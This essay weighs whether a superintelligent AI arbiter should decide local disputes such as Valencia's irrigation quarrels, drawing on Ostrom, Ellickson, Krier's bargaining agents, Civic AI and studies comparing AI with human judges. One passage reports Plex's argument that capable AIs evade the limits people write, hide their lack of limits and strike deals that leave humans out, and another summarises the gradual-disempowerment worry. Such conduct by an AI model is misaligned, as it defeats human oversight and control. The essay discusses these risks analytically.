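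He found that the legal difference had no apparent effect on how people settled trespasses. Nearly everyone believed that an owner was responsible for his animals wherever they strayed. A good neighbour who found strays on their land would phone the owner, help catch the animals and put up with minor damage. A good owner would come promptly, apologise and thank the caller. Ranchers sometimes fed a stray for months without asking for money. In most years, nobody in the county filed a private lawsuit over trespassing livestock.

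Landowners kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom across everything they did together, including water supply, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department. If a rancher's cows ate a farmer's grass, the two could still be even because the rancher had done the farmer a favour over water. Frank Ellis, a rancher, let his cattle roam free, and they once ate a neighbour's hay. The neighbour put his loss at between $300 and $500, but he turned down Ellis's offer of replacement hay because he thought he was partly at fault for stacking it in the open, and he preferred to have Ellis in his debt. An arbiter that awarded him $400, even if that was the correct amount, would have settled the debt he wanted Ellis to keep owing.

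A superintelligent arbiter might be able to account for the water, the fences and the fire department. But the ranchers' system depended partly on neighbours not billing each other. They thought that if your goat ate your neighbour's tomatoes, you should help replant them rather than pay for them, which seemed too cold. One rancher had to work hard to persuade his neighbour to accept a payment of less than $100 for a ruined corn crop.

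People who broke the norms faced gossip, and then threats. Six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal, and Ellickson learned the identities of two people who had shot cattle. One rancher said he had castrated a neighbour's bull after an official promised to have "deaf ears". Gossip didn't work on Ellis, who seemed not to care what anyone thought of him. Doug Heinz, a ranchette owner, seized three of Ellis's cattle, fed them for three months and sent him a bill, which Ellis refused to pay. Heinz sued for $750. Ellis countersued and accused Heinz, who denied it, of shooting two cows. Ellis eventually settled for $400, including legal fees, which his insurer paid.

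Ellickson argued that law takes money and effort to learn and use, while neighbours with a long future together can enforce their own norms with little of either. But the ranchers also gave moral reasons for avoiding court. One of them said "Being good neighbors means no lawsuits", and others were proud of not pressing claims they could have won. A free arbiter would remove the expense, but it wouldn't make asking for a ruling against a neighbour neighbourly. Its most likely users would be people like Heinz, who had tried to get satisfaction informally and failed, and for them it would be clearly better than shooting cows.

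The study is good evidence that people can keep order with little help from courts, but weaker evidence that they do it well. Ellickson interviewed only 28 landowners, sought out those with experience of cattle or the political fights over them, and had no similar county with a cheap, trusted court for comparison. The state also played a part, as county officials warned persistent offenders that their area might become closed range. Ranchers took this seriously because a closure would leave them more exposed to claims after road accidents.

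### If everyone knew the arbiter was better

This case rests on two claims. The first is that local settlement has good effects, such as friendlier neighbours and better-understood rules. Researchers can test this by comparing communities, and the relevant evidence includes experiments on imposed and chosen rules, trials of restorative justice and the work of critics of informal justice. The second is that settling your own disputes is valuable in itself, which needs a different kind of test because measuring the effects can't establish it.

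Suppose farmers on half the canals around Valencia use the arbiter for twenty years, while those on the other half keep the water court. The arbiter makes fewer mistakes than the court. The farmers who use it quarrel less, know the ordinances better and improve them more often, and they can dismiss it whenever they like. Everyone accepts these findings, but the farmers on the other canals still vote to keep their court. If local settlement matters only for its effects, they are making a mistake.

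Someone who let an infallible adviser choose their job, friends and home might have a very good life, but many people would think they had given up something by not choosing for themselves. A community might feel the same about deciding what its members owe each other. Farmers who share a canal, for example, might want to run it themselves, even if they run it a little worse.

The difficulty is that a wrong verdict, unlike a farmer's choices about his own life, falls on somebody else. In the invented comparison above, the forum errs in 20% of disputes and the arbiter in 2%, so keeping the forum means 18 more wrong verdicts in every hundred. A farmer who had voted for the arbiter might lose his crop to one of them, and it is hard to tell him that his neighbours' self-government justifies his loss. The claim is much stronger when both parties want to settle their dispute locally, but even then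 it has limits. Farmers who would accept one extra ruined crop a year to keep their court might reasonably give it up if keeping it meant fifty.

A supporter of the arbiter can also point out that people happily hand over tasks they once did themselves. Few farmers still grind their own flour or set their own broken bones, and they don't feel they have lost anything by leaving that work to millers and doctors. Valencia's farmers have already handed over most of their judging to a few syndics.

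For some tasks, it matters who does them. Bread is just as good if someone else bakes it, but if the upstream farmer sends a machine to apologise for him, his neighbour hasn't really had an apology. Finding out whether the gate stuck is more like baking bread, while forgiving the man who opened it, or agreeing how to treat each other next time, is more like apologising. So even if settling disputes is valuable in itself, the farmers could let an AI examine the gate without losing much of that value.

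The farmers could also choose to let the arbiter decide the whole case. People who ask a friend to settle an argument are still running their own lives. If the value of settling disputes locally lies in self-government, that is a strong objection to a government imposing an arbiter on the canal, but a much weaker one to farmers hiring an arbiter they can still dismiss.

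## The case for putting AI inside or behind local forums

Farmers who can hire an AI arbiter don't have to send it every dispute. They could use AI to prevent disputes, to help them reach a settlement, or to review verdicts they can't accept. Séb Krier has described AI agents that bargain before disputes arise, and Audrey Tang and Caroline Green want each community to have its own AI helper. Ostrom's work suggests a way to use a superintelligent arbiter only for appeals.

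### Agents that bargain before anyone quarrels

Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, but he wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and his neighbour could strike a private deal without a regulator if bargaining were cheap and easy. It usually isn't, because people have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them, and these transaction costs often exceed what the deal is worth. Krier thinks AI agents could cut these costs to almost nothing.

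In Krier's scheme, everyone would have an AI agent that knows their preferences in detail and constantly negotiates for them. In one of his examples, a family whose child has asthma lives on a street that a diesel truck wants to use. The family's agent quotes a high price for entry, and the truck's agent either pays it or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to the hospital, everyone's agents drop their prices to clear the road. Krier expects such agents to be superintelligent, but he rejects a single all-knowing AI, which he thinks would repeat the mistake of central planners who believed they could know what everybody wanted.

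On the canal, the upstream farmer's agent would contact his neighbour's agent as soon as the gate stuck. It might ask for thirty minutes of water now and offer thirty-five in the next round. If that fell within limits both farmers had set in advance, the agents could agree in seconds. The upstream farmer would then open his gate with permission, and the syndics would have no dispute to hear.

The swap might still delay farmers further down the canal. For deals that affect many people, Krier proposes bargaining clubs. His example is homeowners who don't want an ugly building nearby. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Krier says nobody gains by exaggerating, since a high figure can prevent the deal and everyone gets the same price anyway. But if everyone has to agree, the common price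 has to satisfy the person with the highest figure, so someone who expects to be that person still gains by adding a little. As a second safeguard, Krier would charge habitual exaggerators a percentage of whatever price they claim.

In this design, the farmers still decide together who starts with the right to water that passes a shut gate, a choice Krier says agents can't make for them. The agents decide who gets the water on a given morning. If the upstream farmer never gives back his thirty-five minutes, the state acts as "a neutral arbiter with the power to enforce the agreement", and in Valencia the state could presumably leave that job to the water court.

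Starting rights matter even when bargaining is free, because a person's wealth affects what they will accept. Krier himself describes a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a factory because he needs the cash. In a drought, a farmer in debt might voluntarily sell one water turn after another until his crop died. Krier suggests vouchers so that poor people can afford a decent agent, which would get this farmer a better price but would not remove his debts.

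The agents may also differ in negotiating skill. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 paper, had AI models negotiate sales on behalf of consumers and merchants. Some models did much better than others, and some buyers' agents spent more than their users could afford. Newer models may well have stopped overspending, but a farmer whose agent is slightly worse than his neighbour's could still lose a few minutes of water in every deal.

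Free bargaining also leaves some bad incentives in place. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that harm one another by automating too much. Even if they could negotiate at no cost, each would do better by automating anyway, so an agreement among all of them wouldn't hold. Ten farmers who promise to draw less water in a drought would be similarly tempted to break their promise. Krier's agents could prevent many disputes, but the farmers would still need someone to enforce the agents' agreements.

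Krier sees Ostrom as an ally against central planning, but the farmers in her cases dealt with each other, while the farmers in his might never find out that their agents had swapped irrigation turns. A reader who commented on Krier's essay pointed out that some transaction costs are useful, because people reveal something about what they want when they take the trouble to ask for it. A farmer who walks down the canal to ask a favour shows that he takes it seriously and knows he will owe one in return. A request from his agent takes him no effort, so the neighbour learns much less from it. Ellickson's ranchers kept the peace largely through favours of this kind.

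### A steward for one canal

Tang and Green focus more on the relationships between people than on how well an agent serves each person. Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister, and Green is director of research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. Much of their approach, Civic AI, is based on the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care. Its central figure is the kami, a Shinto spirit that belongs to a particular river or grove and looks after only that place. An AI kami would likewise serve only one community.

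In a talk at Google DeepMind, *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang distinguished between making an AI loyal to its user and making AIs help people cooperate. Loyalty alone can make conflict worse. If each farmer had a perfectly loyal agent, each agent might spend the week before the hearing building the strongest case against the other farmer. A kami would work for the canal community instead. According to the Civic AI website, a chatbot tends to flatter a person who talks to it alone, but when a family plans a holiday in a group chat, the same model looks for a plan everyone can accept. This is an observation rather than an experiment, but it gives some reason for both farmers to share one AI.

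Since an AI has no natural attachment to one place, Tang and Green want its designers to build in limits, including caps on its computing power and data, an expiry date, and a rule against taking on new tasks without local consent. Someone other than the kami has to check that it stays within these limits. Their example is a flood-relief bot with a six-week licence. When a housing problem crosses a boundary, the bot records the community's consent and passes the problem to a regional steward. After six weeks, it gives its records to the housing office's permanent water kami and shuts down.

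Tang mentioned a steward for a local irrigation system as an example of a small kami. On the Valencian canal, it could detect the shut gate and alert both farmers and the syndic. If the two men quarrelled anyway, it could show them the same flow records, explain each man's account to the other and suggest terms. If either man refused the terms, the syndics would rule on Thursday as usual. The farmers would have written down beforehand what the kami was allowed to do. A dispute between the canals and a town further up the Turia would go to a regional body, because it couldn't be settled within a single canal.

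Tang and Green admit they haven't worked out who draws the boundaries of "local" or who can send a problem to a higher level. The answers could decide the stuck-gate case. The upstream farmer might say the dispute concerns two fields, while his neighbour says it concerns every old gate on the canal, and each may expect a friendlier hearing at the level he prefers. If either man can escalate alone, disputes will be settled at the canal only when both are content to leave them there.

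The expiry date also has a drawback. A retiring kami passes on maps, tests and institutional records, but never the history of its dealings with individuals. This protects privacy, but the next kami won't know that the two men have argued about the same gate for ten years, or that one of them still owes the other for help with a harvest. The syndic will probably know both, so the community would still depend on people for that memory. Tang and Green might welcome this, since they want people to be able to manage without a kami. Tang compared letting AI make all our decisions, even if the decisions were good, to sending a robot to the gym in our place.

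### Local judges first, the arbiter on appeal

Krier, Tang and Green all avoid giving one AI authority over everyone, but a community might still want a superintelligent arbiter for the cases its own judges get badly wrong. The last of Ostrom's eight design principles suggests that the arbiter could be an additional outer layer. She found that when a resource is part of a larger system, people who manage it well organise their work, including settling disputes, in nested layers. Irrigators in eastern Spain had three or four such layers of their own, inside regional and national government.

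The syndics would hear the stuck-gate case on Thursday, just as they do now. Suppose they believed the gate had jammed but ordered the upstream farmer to pay 500 for the lost crop. Either man could then ask the arbiter to review the case, and it could confirm the award or change it. The farmers would still write the ordinances and the syndics would decide first, but the arbiter's decision on appeal would be final.

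Fairén Guillén's objection that appeals take too long to save the fruit doesn't apply to an arbiter that can rule in minutes. If it heard their appeals, the farmers could apparently keep their public hearing at the cathedral door and still get nearly all of the arbiter's accuracy. But an arbiter that anyone can consult may change what happens on the canal even if nobody ever consults it.

### Bargaining in the arbiter's shadow

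Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, asked how American courts affected divorcing couples who settled out of court, as the great majority did. They argued that the ruling a couple could expect gave each spouse something to bargain with. Suppose a couple own shares worth $10,000, a court would certainly split them equally, and going to court would cost each spouse $1,000. Neither will normally accept less than $4,000, because each would have that much left after going to court.

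The same reasoning applies to the two farmers. Suppose that if they don't settle, they will go to an ordinary court, where the neighbour could expect an award of 600 for his crop and each side would pay 150 in costs. The neighbour would be left with 450, so he should accept any offer above that. The upstream farmer would pay 750 in total, so he should agree to pay anything less. Within that range of 300, they can consider things a judge might ignore, such as an apology or the help one of them gave the other last year.

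If a free arbiter would certainly award 600, the neighbour has no reason to accept less and the upstream farmer has no reason to pay more. That leaves them no room to bargain unless they would give something up to avoid a ruling. The table shows what happens if each would give up 50 to avoid one.

| How the dispute would end without a deal | Least the neighbour accepts | Most the upstream farmer pays | Room to compromise |
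|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Court, costs of 150 a side | 450 | 750 | 300 |
| Court, and each would give up 50 to avoid a ruling | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| Free, predictable arbiter | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Free, predictable arbiter, and each would give up 50 to avoid a ruling | 550 | 650 | 100 |

In a dispute about money, then, the two men have room to compromise only because they value their relationship. Even that room could shrink, because while suing a neighbour is hostile, asking a free arbiter what he owes might come to seem no ruder than looking up a price.

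The two sides have more room to settle if they can trade something besides money. Suppose half an hour of the next turn is worth 450 to the upstream farmer and 700 to his neighbour, whose remaining crop is very dry. Both would rather the upstream farmer give up the water than pay 600. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) makes the general point that splitting a single sum is zero-sum, while bargaining over several resources can leave both sides better off. Krier's agents would be good at finding such trades. But they would also be good at predicting court decisions, so if going to court became cheap, his design would leave little room for compromises over money too.

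Less room to bargain isn't always worse. A rich upstream farmer who can afford the 150 might tell his neighbour to take 450 or sue, knowing that a poor man dreads the expense. Mnookin and Kornhauser thought that the party better able to bear the expense or emotional strain had an advantage in bargaining. A free arbiter would remove this advantage and get the neighbour his 600. It would remove some generosity along with the bullying, and the calculation doesn't show the proportions.

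It is uncertain whether people bargain this way. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law* treats how, and how much, law affects private negotiation as an open question. Its interviews with a small sample of divorced men and women suggest that the effect depends on things like how they frame a claim and how they use lawyers. Ellickson's ranchers settled disputes over stray cattle without regard to the law, but they mostly misunderstood it, and using it was expensive. Farmers with an arbiter on their phones would know exactly what it would award, so I expect they would find that award much harder to ignore.

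### A verdict as a first draft

A free appeal constrains the syndics even more than the two farmers. Suppose both men know that the arbiter would award 600. If the syndics award 500, the neighbour gains 100 by appealing, and if they award 700, the upstream farmer does. Only an award of 600 is safe from appeal, so the syndics must either copy the arbiter or have their award corrected on appeal.

If appealing costs something, a loser will accept any award that differs from the arbiter's by less than that cost. Suppose the arbiter would award 600. If an appeal costs 150, any award between 450 and 750 stands. If it costs 20, the syndics can choose only between 580 and 620. They can therefore depart from the arbiter's award by about the cost of an appeal to account for things the arbiter would ignore, except when a farmer accepts a disappointing award for the sake of peace.

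The hearing would probably change too. A farmer might save his best evidence for the arbiter. Syndics who disliked having their decisions overturned might privately ask the arbiter before ruling, then read out its answer to the crowd outside the cathedral.

One remedy is to allow appeals only on rights and procedure. The arbiter could overturn a verdict if the syndics had refused to hear the upstream farmer or had taken a bribe, but not because it would have chosen a different sum. Mnookin and Kornhauser similarly thought that when parents agree on custody, courts should step in only to protect a child from neglect or abuse. Judges had much wider legal powers but rarely used them. In one English study, courts changed where the child lived in only 0.6% of uncontested cases. In Connecticut, the average uncontested divorce hearing took four minutes.

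Those judges held back partly because they had little time or information, and the arbiter would have plenty of both. While checking the procedure, it might see that the gate had never jammed and that the syndics had believed a liar. Upholding the verdict would then look absurd, but letting the arbiter correct it would bring back appeals on the merits. Losers would also learn to describe factual mistakes as procedural ones, for instance by complaining that the syndics hadn't inspected the hinge properly. If the arbiter did keep to procedure, farmers would have to live with most of the forum's ordinary errors.

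The community could instead forbid the arbiter to predict its rulings. If the farmers know only that the neighbour has a 60% chance of winning 1,000, the expected award is still 600, but the neighbour may settle for less if he is cautious, to avoid the risk of getting nothing. This creates room to compromise, mostly at his expense. Mnookin and Kornhauser showed the same effect with custody. A vague legal standard hurts the parent who can't bear to risk losing the child, while a rule that splits the child's time equally doesn't. A ban on predictions would also be hard to enforce, since another capable AI could forecast rulings from past ones. Keeping the rulings secret would prevent that, but would also remove the public precedents that Forethought wanted as a check on the arbiter.

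Requiring both sides to consent to an appeal would protect the syndics best, but it would also let anyone who had won unfairly keep his winnings. A powerful family that controlled the forum would refuse to go to the arbiter. Among more equal neighbours, consent might not stay voluntary for long. A farmer who is sure of his case will readily agree to an appeal, so people may take a refusal as a sign of guilt, and soon only those with something to hide will refuse.

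A fee would be less drastic. By the arithmetic above, a fee of 100 would leave the syndics free to set an award up to 100 above or below the arbiter's figure, and the arbiter could refund the fee when the syndics' award was badly wrong. The fee would need to vary with income, as the fines in medieval Castellón probably did, or it would deter the poor but not the rich. No version of the appeal keeps both the syndics' full discretion and the arbiter's full accuracy, so the farmers would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

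### Whether a bounded steward can last

Civic AI avoids the problem of appeals to a superior AI, but only if its stewards stay limited and people keep using them. After Tang posted the DeepMind talk online, one reader objected that limited AIs aren't a Nash equilibrium, a situation where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The reader argued that if one group builds an AI without limits, it gets a huge advantage over everyone who kept theirs limited.

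Suppose a farm-supply company offers an adviser that knows every customer's seed orders and debts and has no cap on its computing power. It may give better advice than the canal's kami. Each farmer would have a good reason to ask it about his water, loans and eventually his quarrels, and the kami would become a formality without any takeover.

In the same discussion, Plex, a commenter with a background in AI safety, argued more broadly that systems that seek power tend to end up with more of it, and that a sufficiently capable AI finds ways around the rules people write for it. Plex added that having many AIs might not help, because they could make a deal that leaves humans out. Tang replied that limited AIs are unstable where attack is easier than defence, so people should develop technology that makes defence easier. Cooperation between limited AIs could then be the stable outcome.

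The two continued the argument in SayIt's *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025). Tang pointed to Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase it out before alternatives were commercially ready, which pushed companies to develop them. Plex answered that the replacements had been fairly cheap, and that the world had never held back a technology with anything like AI's economic and strategic value. Plex also thought that hiding an AI's lack of limits would be much easier than detecting it.

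Plex has the stronger argument about very powerful AI. Tang's reply describes a world in which limited AIs would be safe, but it doesn't show how to get there before someone builds an unlimited one. Civic AI promises only partial protection. The argument for it is that no single failure would bring down thousands of separate stewards, which is a good answer to a hacked or faulty arbiter but a weaker one to an AI that could defeat them all. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the approach as a complement to other work on AI safety.

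This matters less for the canal than it might seem. The farmers can't stop an AI that overpowers governments, with or without a kami. But they can limit the farm-supply company's influence. For example, the water court could accept flow records only from the canal's own steward and refuse to hear the company's opinion on who should pay.

### When the forum no longer needs farmers

A forum can also decline without any rival trying to replace it. Imagine a village court where each judge serves for four years and hears forty disputes a year, or 160 in total. If farmers start taking three-quarters of their disputes to an AI arbiter, a judge hears only 40 over her term. With less practice, she will probably make more mistakes, which gives the remaining farmers more reason to leave. The village can lose its court this way even though each farmer made a sensible choice about his own case and nobody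 voted to close it.

A local court can hear few cases and still be healthy. In Valencia, the prospect of a Thursday hearing at the water court probably helps the syndics settle quarrels beforehand. A better sign of decline than a small caseload would be that few people on the canal still knew how to investigate a complaint or run a hearing.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to worry about an AI arbiter even if its rulings are excellent. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, people lose the influence it gave them, and their votes and purchases also carry less weight. They focus on those three systems but say similar arguments could apply to law.

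The water court needs farmers as judges, guards and witnesses. If its verdicts became outrageous, they could stop turning up. An arbiter with sensors on every gate wouldn't need them, so they would have only their formal right to dismiss it, which would be little use once nobody else could do the arbiter's job. Farmers might even lose the necessary skills before the arbiter takes over. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in abilities that they think AI will soon replace, and a young farmer who expects the arbiter to take over may never learn the ordinances.

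*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI, but that objection doesn't help here because a superintelligent arbiter presupposes the same progress. A better reason for doubt is that much of the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from competition, in which firms and states that keep humans in charge lose to those that don't. Farmers who keep their canal's court don't lose water to a canal that has given up its own. They may pay a little more to settle disputes, but probably not enough to put them out of business, so they are freer than a company to keep a slower institution because they want it.

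The farmers would have to keep using their court, though. Tang and Green recommend practising twice a year for the day a kami leaves, and farmers with an arbiter could similarly send every dispute to the syndics for one month in each season. Those whose gates stuck in those months would face a higher risk of a wrong verdict so that everyone else could keep a backup court. It would be fair for the other farmers to compensate them if the arbiter later found a mistake.

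## Whether a more accurate judge gives better answers to local disputes

An arbiter can find a mistake in the syndics' verdict only if the dispute had a right answer. In the stuck-gate case, there is a right answer to whether the gate jammed and to whether the ordinances let a farmer take water out of turn. But suppose the ordinances excuse a farmer who misses his turn "through no fault of his own", and the gate jammed because he hadn't greased the hinge since spring. Whether that was his fault depends on how much care the farmers expect of each other, and they may never have settled that.

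A judge therefore has to find the facts, apply the clear rules and decide what the unclear ones mean. A superintelligent arbiter would probably do much better than the syndics on facts and at least as well on clear rules. It is harder to say what doing better on unclear rules would mean.

### Finding out what happened

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on programs that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. The programs use recorded facts such as age and previous convictions. Judges have these facts too, and they also notice things nobody recorded, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But a defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness can also sway them, and these reveal little about what the defendant will do. Comparisons between programs and judges have given mixed results. In studies of six programs that courts use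 before trial, the predictions scored from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most programs in use are fairly simple formulas, though, so a far more capable AI might score higher.

In canal disputes, the arbiter would never get tired, and flow meters would record some of what the syndic now learns by walking the bank. People would still need to tell the arbiter the rest, for example that the upstream farmer told the same story about his gate last year.

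Neighbours can also be wrong about their own resource. In the early 1940s, wells near the coast began to turn salty in the West Basin, another body of groundwater near Los Angeles. Ostrom reports that many of the people pumping from it thought only the coastal wells were in trouble. A survey completed in 1944 found no natural barrier anywhere to stop the sea, so the whole basin was at risk. When some of the pumpers went to court, a state agency needed four years to work out the basin's geology and how much water more than 500 pumpers were taking. The pumpers would probably have lost nothing by letting a faster arbiter do this work.

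But some events leave little evidence. If the upstream farmer freed his gate before anyone else arrived, the only evidence may be his word and a scratch on the hinge. The arbiter might conclude that there was a 70% chance the gate had jammed, and greater intelligence would not improve the evidence. The canal's users would still need a rule about whether 70% is enough to excuse him. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly argue that data can't determine what risk score should count as high, because that depends on which mistakes people would rather make.

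### Judges and language models on the same cases

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and had the lower court either follow precedent or depart from it. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the earlier experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to try to make the model behave more like the judges, but failed.

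Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used GPT-5 and a fictitious car accident. The human results came from Klerman and Spamann (2024), who had asked 61 federal judges whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The accident happened in one of these states, and both parties lived in the other. Some judges were asked to imagine they sat in Wyoming, which has a clear rule that the law of the place of the accident applies, and others in South Dakota, which uses a vaguer standard, the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. The researchers took that to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

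The judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. Over all versions they followed it 52% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would have. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, an article in a Czech trade magazine, gives the scores of the models that Posner and Saran tested:

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
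|---|---:|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

All of these models are older than the ones in use in December 2026, so the low scores are weak evidence about current AI. The perfect scores are more informative, because a superintelligent arbiter should do at least as well.

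These results are a poor guide to how far an AI would outperform Valencia's syndics. The judges had 50 minutes to apply another state's rules to an unfamiliar problem, whereas the syndics apply their own canals' ordinances year after year. Many of those ordinances are probably as simple as Wyoming's rule. If the fine for drawing water out of turn is 20, an AI and a syndic will usually both impose it.

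The judges' low score also has several possible explanations. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, report that judges who were supposed to use South Dakota's vague standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident anyway. This makes it hard to tell whether clear rules constrain judges better than vague standards. Wyoming's clear rule always pointed to the place of the accident and South Dakota's standard to the parties' home state, so judges who simply preferred the place of the accident would have seemed more obedient in Wyoming.

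### When following the rule is the mistake

*Silicon Formalism* counted every departure from the law as an error, but Posner and Saran didn't conclude that the judges had been careless. A vague standard leaves judges some discretion, and they may have used it to avoid a result they thought unjust. In their earlier paper, quoted by Norton and Rapoport (2025), Posner and Saran wrote that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because people can depart from a rule when following it would do harm. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them to be judges.

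Two Japanese villages in Ostrom's book show why a community might want both kinds of judge. A judge who enforced every rule to the letter would have done well in Shiwa but badly in Yamanaka. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in Yamanaka broke the rules of the common forest by going in at night, cutting trees that were too large and using forbidden tools. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet because they knew the villagers were desperate and expected the trouble to pass. The villagers took no more than they had to, and the forest survived. In Shiwa, during a severe drought, a single broken dike could have ruined other people's crops. The temptation to break one was so strong, even for the guards, that all the men patrolled the dikes together every night.

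The two experiments don't show that the federal judges had the Yamanaka inspectors' good sense. A sympathetic portrait of a war-crimes defendant may be a poor reason to decide his appeal differently, and in the car accident case, sympathy made no detectable difference. But Klerman and Spamann reported in 2021 that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. Those judges may have thought the cap unfair, or just liked plaintiffs. A better test would mix cases in which nearly everyone agrees that the rule gives a bad result with cases in which it gives a good one, and check whether judges depart from the rule only in the bad ones, as a wise judge would.

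Posner and Saran thought that whether GPT-4o was the better judge depended less on progress in AI than on questions that have puzzled legal scholars for centuries. Similarly, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in an abstract that anyone who wants AI to improve judging must already have an ideal of good judging in mind (*Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

A community can write some leniency into its rules. According to Ostrom, users of a lasting commons promise each other to follow the rules except in dire emergencies, provided that most others do too. An arbiter could apply that exception as faithfully as any other rule. GPT-4o's failure to imitate the judges doesn't prove that a far better AI couldn't learn when to be lenient. But somebody still has to decide what counts as an emergency, such as how hungry a village must be.

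### An AI arbitrator for building disputes

Businesses can already ask an AI to draft a binding decision. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes a service that the association opened in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties, both of whom must agree to use it. The service's developers trained it on more than 1,500 past awards, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), and it takes only low-value cases without live witnesses or complex questions of fact or law.

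National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the steps in an AI arbitration. The claimant uploads evidence and legal authorities, and the respondent answers. The AI summarises the case, and both parties check the summary and comment on it. A human arbitrator reads the summary and comments, then confirms how the AI should structure its legal analysis. The AI analyses the case and drafts an award. The human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, changes it if necessary and issues the final award.

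In early tests this took 20–25% less time and cost roughly 35–45% less than an ordinary documents-only arbitration. The association projects that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40–50%, which is about twice the time saving found in the tests. Even 30 days is longer than the 21 days a case can wait in Valencia, though a building dispute usually involves far more documents.

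None of these figures measures accuracy. In February 2026, Akin Gump was still waiting for reliable data on the quality of the awards. It would help to know how often the human arbitrators change the AI's draft and how many of those changes affect who wins. The association doesn't seem to have published this, or how many parties have chosen the service. Even a low rate of changes would be ambiguous, because the drafts might be excellent or the arbitrators might have stopped reading them closely.

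The service's AI arbitrator reads documents but hears no witnesses, which also limits its use in canal disputes. Valencia's court decides them by hearing people, without written documents. The stuck gate is a low-value dispute between two parties, but it depends mostly on whether one man is telling the truth about a hinge, so for now the service would leave it to a person.

Parties can also use the same technology without submitting to a decision. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a simulator that gives one side a non-binding forecast of how an arbitrator might decide. Construction firms can therefore already use a predicted award when they negotiate, though the forecast may be wrong.

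### Who counts as an individual

Ostrom introduced her principle on disputes by criticising theoretical models in which the rules are unambiguous and all-knowing outside officials enforce them. In real communities, she wrote, applying the rules is "never unambiguous", even when the users themselves do it. A superintelligent arbiter would come close to the all-knowing official in those models, but the rules it had to apply would still be ambiguous.

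Her example was a rule that each irrigator must send one individual for one day to help clean the canals before the rainy season. An irrigator might send a child under ten or a relative over seventy, count four hours as a day, or claim that clearing the stretch beside his own farm was his share. Some farmers look for such readings to avoid the work, but others honestly misunderstand the rule. If a few get away with sending weak workers, the rest feel foolish for sending strong ones. Eventually only children and old people turn up, and the canals stay blocked.

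Suppose a farmer sends his 72-year-old father to clear silt from the canal and a neighbour complains. The arbiter could check the minutes of the meeting that made the rule, which might show that the farmers meant to include their parents. It could check whether older men had been accepted for the past twenty years. It could also consider the rule's purpose, which the father serves if he shifts as much silt as the average worker. But by that test a frail man of thirty wouldn't count, and the farmers might prefer a simple age limit to having someone measure how much work their relatives can do.

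The minutes may not contain an answer, past practice may be mixed, and the farmers may disagree about the purpose. The arbiter could still rule out some answers. It might predict, as Ostrom did, that accepting small children would ruin the arrangement. It could show that a limit of 60 would be hard on families whose sons had moved away. But if limits of 70 and 75 would both work, there may be nothing more for a smarter arbiter to discover. The farmers need to agree on a limit, and they could reasonably choose either.

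The Raymond Basin's pumpers were in this position even after the state agency had given them the facts. In Ostrom's simplified version, landowners who used the water on their own land were pumping 12,000 acre-feet a year and everyone else was pumping 18,000. Together they had to cut back to the safe yield of 21,900. Under one legal doctrine, a judge might have let the landowners keep all 12,000, leaving about 10,000 for the others. Under another, the others might have kept their 18,000, leaving the landowners about 4,000. The pumpers instead agreed that everyone would cut back in proportion, which gave the landowners 8,760 and the others 13,140. They justified this with a new legal idea, "mutual prescription", under which each of them had acquired rights against all the rest by openly taking too much for years. California's Supreme Court upheld the result. Even if an arbiter had found the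 safe yield quickly, it couldn't have found the pumpers' solution in the law at the time.

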